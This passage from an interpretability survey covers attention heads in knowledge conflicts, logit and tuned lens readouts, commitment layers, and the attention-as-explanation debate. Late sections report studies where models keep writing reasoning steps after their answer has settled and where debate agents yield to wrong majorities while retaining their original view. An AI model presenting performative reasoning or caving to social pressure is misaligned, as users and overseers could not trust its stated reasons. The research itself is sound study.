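Jin and colleagues searched for heads with path patching, the method used to find the name movers in GPT-2 small. Their prompts state a false capital and then ask for the capital. They scored each head's support for the false capital by replacing its output with the output it produces when an "unknown" marker takes that capital's place in the prompt, then measuring how the gap between the two answers' probabilities changed. They scored support for the true capital in the same way, but hid the country's name instead.

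To favour one answer, they then set to zero the whole output of the heads with the lowest scores for it, meaning those that work against it most. They usually removed 5% of all heads, which is about 51 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B, an older relative of Llama 3.1 8B.

Across eight models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2 families, removing the heads that work against the true capital raised the average share of true answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing those that work against the false one raised the average share of false answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The approach therefore works on Llama models, though the number of heads removed is consistent with the idea that these models distribute the computation across more heads.

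Jin and colleagues also tested other kinds of facts by removing the heads they had found on capitals, without searching for new ones. The table gives the share of true answers before and after the removal.

| Model | Capital | Official language | Country of a city | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 42.2% → 74.4% | 37.2% → 50.9% | 41.5% → 53.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 53.3% → 90.2% | 49.7% → 71.5% | 41.3% → 41.8% | 39.1% → 66.0% |
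| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 18.8% → 73.7% | 52.9% → 76.9% | 30.9% → 90.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6% → 86.3% | 1.6% → 71.2% | 26.2% → 47.7% | 5.6% → 11.9% |

Their conclusion that the heads are universal is too strong, since all four relations concern geography and the gains range from almost nothing to 70 points. Locating the heads did also help with realistic questions that came with retrieved passages, where removing 3% of GPT-2 XL's heads to make it rely more on the passages raised its recall of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2%.

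Unlike the 94% figure, these percentages count every prompt, including those where the model gave a third answer. In OPT-1.3B, removing the heads that work against the false answer should have increased the false answers about continents. It cut true answers from 19.2% to 1.6%, but it also cut false answers from 80.8% to 44.1%, and the model gave neither answer on more than half of the prompts. If only the two candidates had been counted, the removal would have seemed to work, with false answers rising from 81% to 96%.

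Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B, a closer relative of Llama 3.1 8B. To measure each head's total effect, they scaled its output and let the change carry through the rest of the model, then kept the heads that helped most. They selected heads using four examples and typically edited five heads. When the prompt gave a false sentence followed by the same sentence to complete, the edit raised average accuracy across six kinds of facts from 11.0% to 77.4%. Removing heads by the method of Jin and colleagues raised it to 78.1%.

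A small number of heads can thus control the answer in a very similar model. It is therefore more likely that direct attribution picked the wrong heads in Llama 3.1 8B than that no small group of heads matters there. However, the edits also differed. Li and colleagues scaled a head's entire output and tuned the scaling factors on validation data, whereas the Llama 3.1 experiment strengthened only single attention links by a preset factor.

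### Heads without a fixed role

Li and colleagues found that some heads in Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, favour the model's memory on some prompts and the context on others, although labels such as "memory head" and "context head" suggest that a head always favours the same source. They compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts containing a whole paragraph of invented evidence for the same false capital. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the false answer.

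| Head removed | Single false sentence | Paragraph of false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

L9H3 and L13H5 suppressed the false answer when the prompt contained a single sentence but supported it when the prompt contained a paragraph. A researcher who located these heads on the shorter prompts and strengthened them to protect a model from misinformation could make the model more likely to give false answers on the longer ones.

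Removing more heads did not always raise the target answer's probability further. Under the paragraph condition, the unedited model gave the target answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researcher tested it alone.

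Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE to address this problem. It runs the model once without changes and records the chosen heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. In Gemma, editing in a single run raised average accuracy on single-sentence conflicts from 11.3% to 59.4%, and JuICE raised it to 75.3%. On paragraph conflicts, accuracy was 0.2% without editing, 52.7% with single-run editing and 73.4% with JuICE.

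JuICE also worked on unrelated topics. With heads selected only on capitals, it raised accuracy on company headquarters from 0.7% to 60.0%, close to the 64.2% that Gemma achieves with no false statement. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that the heads the removal method found on capitals also worked for official languages but not for headquarters. The difference may come partly from how the heads were selected, since JuICE keeps only those that help, or at least do no harm, under every type of conflict in the selection set.

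They also show mathematically how one head can serve both sources. In a simplified two-layer transformer, a single head in the second layer can read from both the subject of a known fact and a word that it could copy. The model gives the known answer when

$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3$$

Here $C_2$ and $C_1$ set the attention scores for the subject and the copied word, while $C_4$ and $C_3$ set how strongly the head raises the corresponding answers. The same head can therefore favour either answer, depending on how the prompt affects its attention. The proof that training produces such a head relies on further simplifications, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't establish that Gemma's heads work this way. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites these findings as a reason to doubt that intervening on a single head can steer a model robustly.

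L10H0 in GPT-2 small fits this description. It favours the false answer in the iPhone prompt, but *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it as an "argument passer" in prompts that ask for a country's capital. There it carries the country's name to the last position, where the model needs it to recall the capital. L10H0 apparently moves a relevant word forward, and whether this helps the true answer depends on the word.

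A head can also be specific to a topic. Yu and colleagues made Pythia 1.4B repeat false capitals by reversing the output of L15H7, which they call a memory head. When they projected the main directions in the head's output weights onto the vocabulary, many of the top tokens were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greece" and "Brazil". The same edit failed on CounterFact, which covers a wider range of topics. The model gave smaller shares of both true and false answers, and more invalid ones.

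Even on capitals, the edit changed more than which of two cities the model chose. The unedited model gave the false capital on 26% of prompts and the true one on 43%. On nearly a third it gave neither, and many of those answers just repeated the country's name. The edit raised the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, out of 62,992. Reversing L15H7 led the model to reproduce the prompt's sentence, including the false capital. Yu and colleagues suggest that the edit may strengthen copying, so its success isn't clear evidence that L15H7 stores or retrieves capitals.

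### When an image contradicts what the model knows

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the iPhone study, applies that study's two tools to vision-language models. It gives a model an image of an absurd scene, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and a sentence to complete, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gives "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the image lowers that to 17%, and "sun" becomes the most likely word at 26%. Across more than 430 examples per model, adding the image reduced the share of answers that fit common knowledge to 27% in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma3-12B.

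As in GPT-2, attention blocks tended to favour the new information, and the most one-sided heads were in the late layers. But the heads that favour knowledge seem to work differently. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 attend to the false answer and lower its logit. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favour the image put about 60% of their attention on it, while the 20 that most favour knowledge put only about 28% there and attend mainly to the text.

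Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on image tokens by $1-\lambda$ in the heads that favour the image, and the weights on text tokens by $1+\lambda$ in the heads that favour knowledge. They report that this edit can steer the models towards either source. It changes how 40 heads attend to every image or text token, so it is far less precise than changing two links in GPT-2. They chose 20 heads per group because this number gave a good balance between factual accuracy and stability. They located the heads separately in each model, so the result supports reusing the method but not particular heads.

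*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) includes the check that half of the GPT-2 prompts failed. It uses 469 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and analyses only the examples where the unmodified model names the colour in the image when asked about the image, and the usual colour when asked what colour the object normally is. This confirms that both answers are available to the model. However, the question also specifies which source to use, whereas the iPhone prompt does not.

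## Finding the layer at which an answer is settled

Knowing which heads move the margin leaves open how deep in the network the answer can still change. Researchers often summarise this in a single number, the commitment layer, which is the first layer from which the final answer leads in the readout and stays ahead. If $t^{l}$ is the leading token in the readout after layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, the commitment layer is

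$$l^{*} = \min\{\,l : t^{k} = t^{L}\ \text{for every}\ k \ge l\,\}$$

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) calls the same quantity "prediction depth". The term comes from a 2021 study of image classifiers, which used prediction depth to measure how hard an example is.

### One run, five commitment layers

Suppose an eight-layer model ends by preferring "Google" to "Apple". The table gives invented readouts from a single run.

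| Layer | Margin, logit lens | Probability of "Google", logit lens | Margin, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | under 1% | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | under 1% | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 28% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 83% | 2.5 |

In the logit lens, "Google" first leads at layer 2, but "Apple" retakes the lead, and "Google" stays ahead only from layer 5 onward. Requiring a probability above 50% puts the settling point at layer 7, and lowering the threshold to 25% puts it at layer 6. In the tuned lens, "Google" stays ahead from layer 3 onward.

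The result also depends on which tokens count as competitors. If "Google" is ahead of "Apple" at layers 5 and 6 but "the" ranks above both with 40% of the probability, then "Google" doesn't take a lasting lead over the full vocabulary until layer 7.

Noise affects the first-lead rule most. Suppose the early readouts of a four-option question rank the options at random, independently at each layer. The final answer then leads at least once in the first ten layers with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. The lasting-lead rule picks too early a layer only if the final answer also leads by chance in the random layers just before the real change, so its average error is at most $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac13$ of a layer.

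A steady bias causes larger errors. If the early readouts always favour "A", the lasting-lead rule can place the commitment layer at layer 1 for every question where the model's final answer is "A". Calculating the commitment layer separately for each answer would reveal the bias.

### What an early lead establishes

If "Google" takes the lead at layer 5 and keeps it, stopping the model there gives the same answer as running the remaining layers. Some methods for saving computation rely on this.

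The later layers may still affect the choice after one answer takes the lead. In the table they raise the margin from 0.3 to 2.5, and on a slightly different prompt they might reverse it. The lead also doesn't show that the model uses the information behind it, because the lead could come from the tuned lens's constant.

Activation patching can test whether an answer is settled by layer $l$ without using a lens. It copies the state at the last position after layer $l$ from a run that answers "B" into a run that answers "A". The remaining layers can still attend to the whole A prompt at the earlier positions. If the output is still "A", they recomputed the answer from the prompt, so the copied state had not settled it. If the output changes to "B", the copied state carried the answer and the later layers didn't overturn it.

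The first layer from which the swap works can come before or after the commitment layer. The swap may work earlier because a state can fix the answer before its coordinates match those of the unembedding matrix. It may also work later, if the lens favours the right answer because of a bias or a loose association before the model has computed that answer from the prompt.

### Choosing the content and naming the letter

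To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then output its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, showed that a model can have some ability to find the right option without being able to give its letter. They tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 exam-style questions, and scored either the letter or the text of the answer.

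| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The mid-sized model beat the 25% expected from guessing only when it could answer with the option's text. An artificial test required no knowledge and asked only for the option that matched a given token, yet only the largest model beat chance. So a model can score low on MMLU because it has trouble linking an answer's content to its letter.

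Lieberum and colleagues looked for that step in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, by using direct logit attribution on 128 prompts. They scored each head and MLP block by its effect on the right letter's logit minus its average effect on the logits of all four letters, so a component that raised all four equally scored zero. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, made up 80% of the total positive score. Copying in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that other answer.

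Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attended from the last position to the correct letter and copied it. L40H62 had the largest direct effect of any component. L24H18 instead attended to the text of the correct option and passed on information that changed the queries of the correct letter heads, so its total effect was far larger than its direct effect.

Some such relay is necessary because each letter comes before the text of its option, so the causal mask keeps the state at "B" from containing anything about option B. The final position has to get information about which option is right from elsewhere before a head there can select the letter. In Chinchilla, information about the content arrives around layer 24 and the letter around layer 40. Lieberum and colleagues had not verified every step of this process.

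They also studied how a correct letter head recognises the right letter. The queries and keys seemed to encode something like "third item in the list", and reducing them to three dimensions did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. When random letters replaced A to D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When numbers replaced them, the model itself did badly and these heads contributed nothing. Part of what the heads match is therefore tied to the letters A to D.

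*Answer, Assemble, Ace* studied the same question in open models and used the swap directly. It covers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 7B Instruct, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Alongside MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the researchers built a task in which the model only has to name the letter of the right option. It gives the model "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and four colours. They placed the right option in each of the four positions and swapped states between these versions.

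Patching in a state from layer 24 changed Olmo's answer, while states from earlier layers hardly changed it, though layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching smaller parts of layer 24 traced the effect to its attention block and, within that, to a single head. Layer 24 stood out on both the colour task and HellaSwag, even though HellaSwag is much harder for Olmo.

But the logit lens showed the letter's biggest gains at layers 26 and 29. The state determined the answer at least two layers before the answer became prominent in the readout, so estimating the commitment layer from the logit lens would have placed it too late.

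The later gains came from a few components. At layer 29 both the attention block and the MLP block raised the letters' logits, but the MLP block raised all four about equally. The margin between the letters grew through the attention blocks of layers 26, 27 and 29, where one to four of the 32 heads in each block produced nearly all of the increase.

Unusual labels add another stage to the process. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's readouts first gave probability to A, B, C and D, none of which was in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29, and Qwen's switched at layer 23. The patching results matched the lens here, as swapped states in Olmo reliably produced the new labels only from layer 29 onwards.

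Layer 29 also mattered when the researchers swapped states between a lettered and a numbered version with the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 fixes the position of the answer and layer 29 fixes the symbol at that position. If so, Olmo doesn't settle the answer at a single layer, even on one question, because it can settle on the third option before it settles on "R".

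Checkpoints from Olmo's training show why a probability threshold is a poor way to compare models. Between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, the base model's accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100%. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, it ranked the right letter first by only a small margin, and it gave that letter nearly all the probability only after further training. An early checkpoint could therefore answer every question correctly without the right letter's probability ever crossing a 50% threshold.

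### Early guesses at short answers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token after each layer. After Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in the language for more than 75% of passages, while only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. Nearly 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. According to the researchers, early layers base their predictions on word frequency because they have gathered little context, and later layers refine them.

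The tuned lens could produce the same pattern by itself, so Gupta and colleagues ran two tests. They compared each token's average probability in the early readouts with its average in the final output, and found that the lens didn't inflate the probabilities of common words. They also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

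The first test can't distinguish between the two explanations. A lens that ignored the state and always printed the model's average prediction would match those averages perfectly, and its top token would always be a common word. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in Claude's early layers, where the tuned lens's advantage came from its constant. The second test is better evidence, since training barely rewarded the retrained lens for predicting "the". But a constant that raises the logits of other common words might also raise the logit of "the" if their rows in the unembedding matrix are similar.

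Gupta and colleagues also argue that an artefact of the lens would appear at every layer, but it need not, because a trained lens falls back on the average only where the state offers little else to predict from. The plain logit lens can't settle the question, because its top tokens in early layers are mostly rare words, which the researchers attribute to the lens failing there. The evidence supports the conclusion that early states contain little that predicts the next word better than frequency does. Determining whether the prediction of "the" at layer 1 comes from the model itself would require a test with the constant removed.

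The study's second finding concerns questions with a fixed set of answers, such as MMLU's four letters or the labels "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, then changed places in the second half. The readouts were also biased towards particular answers. Pythia's leaned towards "A" in the middle layers, and on reviews "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. So when Pythia labels a review positive, an early lead for "positive" is very weak evidence that the answer was settled early.

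To test this division, Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the last position from a film-review prompt into an MMLU run. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they swapped the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they swapped it in a later one. In three of the four models, this change came near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens ranked them there only in a later layer, since words such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top.

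This swap shows when the state determines the kind of answer, but not when the model selects one letter over another. Testing that would require two prompts with the same options, as in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*.

Each token of a multi-token answer has its own commitment layer. In Pythia, a correct one-token answer to a factual question first reached the top rank at around layer 15. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached it at about layer 27, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12. Each token narrows the options for the next, so the first is the hardest to predict. When the model recalled a wrong fact, however, long answers did not need more layers than short ones.

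The same measure put words like "the" at about layer 5 and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Some of that gap arises because early readouts are biased toward common words. If "the" is the default, it counts as an early success whenever the passage continues with "the". Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement using the last layer at which a token entered the top ranks and found similar results. This rules out brief appearances in the top ranks, but not a default token that stays there through every layer and happens to be correct.

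### Wrong answers and overturned ones

If hard questions take more computation, a model might settle on its answer at a later layer when it is uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens on five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, using 11 multiple-choice datasets. They counted wrong answers as uncertain and compared only the probabilities of the answer letters.

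The chosen letter's probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers. The jump was abrupt even when averaged over many questions. If it had occurred at widely different layers for different questions, the average would have risen gradually, so it must occur at a similar depth for most of them.

For each model and dataset, Kim and colleagues also calculated the correlation between giving a wrong answer and committing late. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. (They report in the text that 80% are below 0.3, but the table gives 68%.) A correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for 9% of the variance in the other. Models therefore commit slightly later when they answer wrongly, but the commitment layer is a poor predictor of whether any single answer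 is wrong. In two of the five models, the delay for wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did better.

The study did not intervene on the model, and Olmo's results suggest another explanation for the shared jump. If the answer is settled at one layer and a few later heads write the corresponding letter, the lens will show the jump at those heads for both easy and hard questions, even though the answer could be settled earlier on easy ones. Wrong answers are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because a model that has learned a false fact may assign it a high probability.

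The full sequence of readouts contains more information than the commitment layer alone. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. Its inputs described the logit lens readout at every layer, including how spread out the probabilities were and how highly the output token ranked. Across six models, the classifier was right 73% to 78% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 7B its accuracy was 75%, compared with 57% for always predicting the more common outcome. Features from the tuned lens did no better.

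A commitment layer also doesn't show whether another candidate led earlier and then lost. The standard example comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which put worked examples with either right or wrong answers in the prompt and decoded the model's predictions from its intermediate layers. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in early layers but sharply different ones after a "critical layer". After that layer, the accuracy of the decoded predictions fell from layer to layer when the examples were wrong. On some questions, therefore, the right answer led in the middle of the network before a wrong one replaced it.

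Halawi and colleagues traced part of this to heads in late layers that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false answers. Removing these heads reduced the effect, which supports the claim that late copying overturns the better answer, much as copying heads in GPT-2 small push "Google" past "Apple". For such a prompt, the commitment layer of the wrong answer would be high, but it would not show that the model had favored the right answer in earlier layers.

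### Answers that form before the written reasoning ends

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they run through all their layers again for each new token, so an answer can settle at a point in the text as well as at a depth in the network. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took readouts at the end of each reasoning step in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the true answer's token a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

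Most of the mismatches came after the readout had stabilised. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 of them into overlapping types, and in 58% of the mismatches the model kept writing plausible steps while the answer's probability barely changed.

The agreement score is hard to interpret because steps where neither the readout nor the text has the answer also count as agreement. If the answer appears only in the last step of a ten-step trace, a lens that never detected anything would agree with the text on the other nine steps and score 0.9. The scores also vary in ways that model size doesn't explain. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. The scores may reflect how each model formats its answers.

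The readout also tracks only the true answer, whichever answer the model favours, so it does not detect when a model settles early on a wrong option.

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with two other readouts. Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words, agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not, so the logit lens probably dates commitment too late more often than too early. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps, but this is weaker support because the tuned lens builds on the logit lens and may share its mistakes.

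For a causal check, they took the direction $\hat{d}$ of the answer's token in the unembedding matrix and subtracted it from the state $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h' \cdot \hat{d} = (1-\alpha)\,(h \cdot \hat{d})$$

This switched the final answer between right and wrong in at most 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. But Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. Only a strength of 1 removes the direction. At 10, the state contains nine times the original amount with the opposite sign, which tests whether a strong push against the answer changes it. They used 20 to 60 questions per setting. The results are evidence that the direction affects the output, but they provide little evidence about the step at which the model settled on an answer.

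Changing the text gave better evidence on that point. When Li and colleagues replaced the steps written after commitment with other text, accuracy changed by only −0.002, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a step written after commitment gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. The steps the readout marks as superfluous do seem to matter less for the answer, whatever the readout measures.

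### Agents that give in to a majority

A model can also state one answer while its internal states carry traces of another. Ni and Zou (2026) studied this in *Silent Dissent*, using debates between several copies of a model. One agent answers a question alone, scripted peers then unanimously give a wrong answer, and the agent answers again. They asked whether an agent that switches has dropped its first view.

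Ni and Zou first applied the readout to multiple-choice letters. As a check, they included cases where a coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the readout should have found the agent's own letter. At a layer chosen in advance, the readout ranked that letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Without this check, they might have taken the absence of the original letter in agents that switched answers as a sign that those agents were sincerely persuaded.

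They next examined an intermediate step that the agent never has to output. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" with "Madrid", a model first has to work out "Spain". The peers keep answering "Rome". If "Spain" is still readable inside the agent when it answers "Rome", the agent has computed a premise of "Madrid", the answer it gave up.

The main measure is how often the intermediate name ranked among the top 100 tokens in a preselected band of layers, minus the same figure for an unrelated name. The table covers only agents that gave in to three peers. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the agent couldn't see its own first answer.

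| Model | Agents that gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Hiding the first answer rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent gets "Spain" from its own earlier answer, "Madrid". It also changed how often agents gave in, from 8% to 89% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B.

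These results don't establish a lead. With the cut-off at the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the other three models. The advantage over the logit lens also depends on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the advantage disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. They had registered their hypotheses and layers before the main tests, so they are unlikely to have picked the cut-off to suit the result.

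A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator dictated the answer, the original intermediate name almost disappeared from the readouts of three models, even though no one had argued against it. An agent that has been told what to answer may not compute its own answer at all.

To test whether the remaining trace could still affect the output, Ni and Zou added the Jacobian lens direction for the original intermediate name to the states of agents that had given in. This made the original answer the most likely next token in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they used an unrelated name. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with error ranges that touch. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength afterwards. In Gemma, where the intermediate name had been about as readable as in Qwen3.6-27B, adding its direction had no more effect than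 adding that of an unrelated name. In Llama it had no effect. Adding the direction for the answer itself worked in all four models, so the method could change the output.

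## What these methods can and cannot explain

Logit inspection picked out L10H7 as a head that lowers the logit of "Google", and strengthening its attention to "Google", together with that of L11H10, made GPT-2 small answer "Apple" far more often. It is tempting to conclude that when the unedited model answers "Apple", it does so because of these heads. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The readout is accurate, so the heads' outputs really do lower the logit of "Google".
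2. The model uses what the readout shows.
3. The edit changes the answer through the named path, which runs from the attribute position through the two heads to the logit of "Google".
4. The same path decides the answer when nobody edits the model.
5. The finding holds for prompts outside the test set.

### Accurate readouts

The logit lens is exact only at the last layer. For earlier layers, a researcher needs evidence that the readout depends on the prompt and not just on the lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared the lens margins of five open models at each depth on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The models agreed little in early layers, and agreement rose about halfway through the network. For pairs of unrelated words, such as "fun" and "new", agreement fell with depth. The late readouts therefore probably contain some information about the questions themselves.

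An intermediate state could still encode the answer in coordinates that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode correctly. This is a serious objection to claims about the layer at which "Google" becomes the leading candidate, but it matters much less for the claim about L10H7. That claim relies on direct logit attribution, which doesn't require decoding intermediate states, though it measures only direct effects.

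### Readable and used

Information can be present in a state without affecting the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 trained classifiers on models' internal states and built a rich catalogue of what those states contain. They advise care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. Northeastern's course material applies the same caution to the English words that appear when a model translates French into Chinese. Even if the words are not an artefact of the lens, they may be a by-product that no later block uses.

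Evidence that a model uses readable content comes from erasing or swapping that content and checking that the answer changes to match, as in the causal tests of lens directions. A simpler argument also applies to heads near the end of the network. The unembedding matrix is applied to the whole final state, so any part of a head's output that remains there affects the logits. Later components can erase that output, but only one attention block and two MLP blocks follow L10H7.

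### The debate over attention as explanation

Attention weights are also readable, and researchers long displayed them as heat maps over the input to show which words a prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the resulting states $h_t$ with weights $\alpha_t$. For a two-way classification, the output was

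$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability.

They ran three tests:

- **Correlation.** They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two other measures agreed better with each other.
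- **Shuffling.** They reassigned the weights to random words 100 times per text. The output often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.
- **Adversarial search.** For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than a small threshold, 0.01 for classification. They often found weights close to the maximum possible difference.

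In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. This would happen if $\theta \cdot h_t$ were −4.6 at both words, because the formula would then give 0.01 with all the weight on either one. A recurrent network can easily produce such states, because the state at "was" may contain information from other words in the review. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple network that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65.

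In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the weights directly, by shuffling them or searching for new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one.

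The experiments in "Attention is not not Explanation" covered two-way classification tasks. The first set all attention weights equal. This hardly changed performance on two news datasets, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Another experiment retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary without an adversary. On texts from patients without diabetes, the weights differed a great deal between runs, which made the adversarial weights there less surprising.

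Next, they trained complete models as adversaries, rewarding each for matching the original model's predictions while using different attention weights across the whole dataset. These models performed as well as the original on test data, but their weights usually couldn't differ from the original's as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that this kind of training did not yield different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

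Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a simple network that saw each word without its context, and imposed attention weights from different sources on it. The table gives the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
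| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, and on film reviews the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights. The original model had therefore learned which words matter, even though other weights could reproduce its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter still conceded that adversaries should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

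*Surrogate Fidelity* adds evidence from current language models. The researchers deleted one sentence of a BoolQ prompt at a time and recorded the change in the margin between the two answers, called the sentence's attribution. Attention weights were very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904 ($r^2$ is the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in another). But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variance in another model's attributions, with a median $r^2$ of 0.002. Differences between models can't explain this, since one model's attributions accounted for 0.451 of the variance in another's. The comparison is somewhat biased against attention, because attention weights are never negative, while attributions can be.

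A displayed weight shows how strongly a head reads from "Google", but not whether reading more from it raises or lowers the margin. Changing the weight and running the rest of the model shows this, which is the main thing an edit adds. The adversarial search doesn't refute the claim about L10H7, because that claim doesn't require the head's weights to be the only ones compatible with the answer.

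Two problems from the debate still apply to these methods. First, a transformer's state at "Google" also contains information from earlier words, so an edit to that link tests the effect of everything stored at the position. Second, attention scaling, score shifts and knockout all detach the attention weights from the queries and keys that normally produce them, which is what Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to.

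### Whether the edit works through the named path

Counting a model's answers before and after an edit doesn't show what path the edit's effect took through the model. Recording each candidate's logit gives better evidence of that path, as does holding later components at their original outputs.

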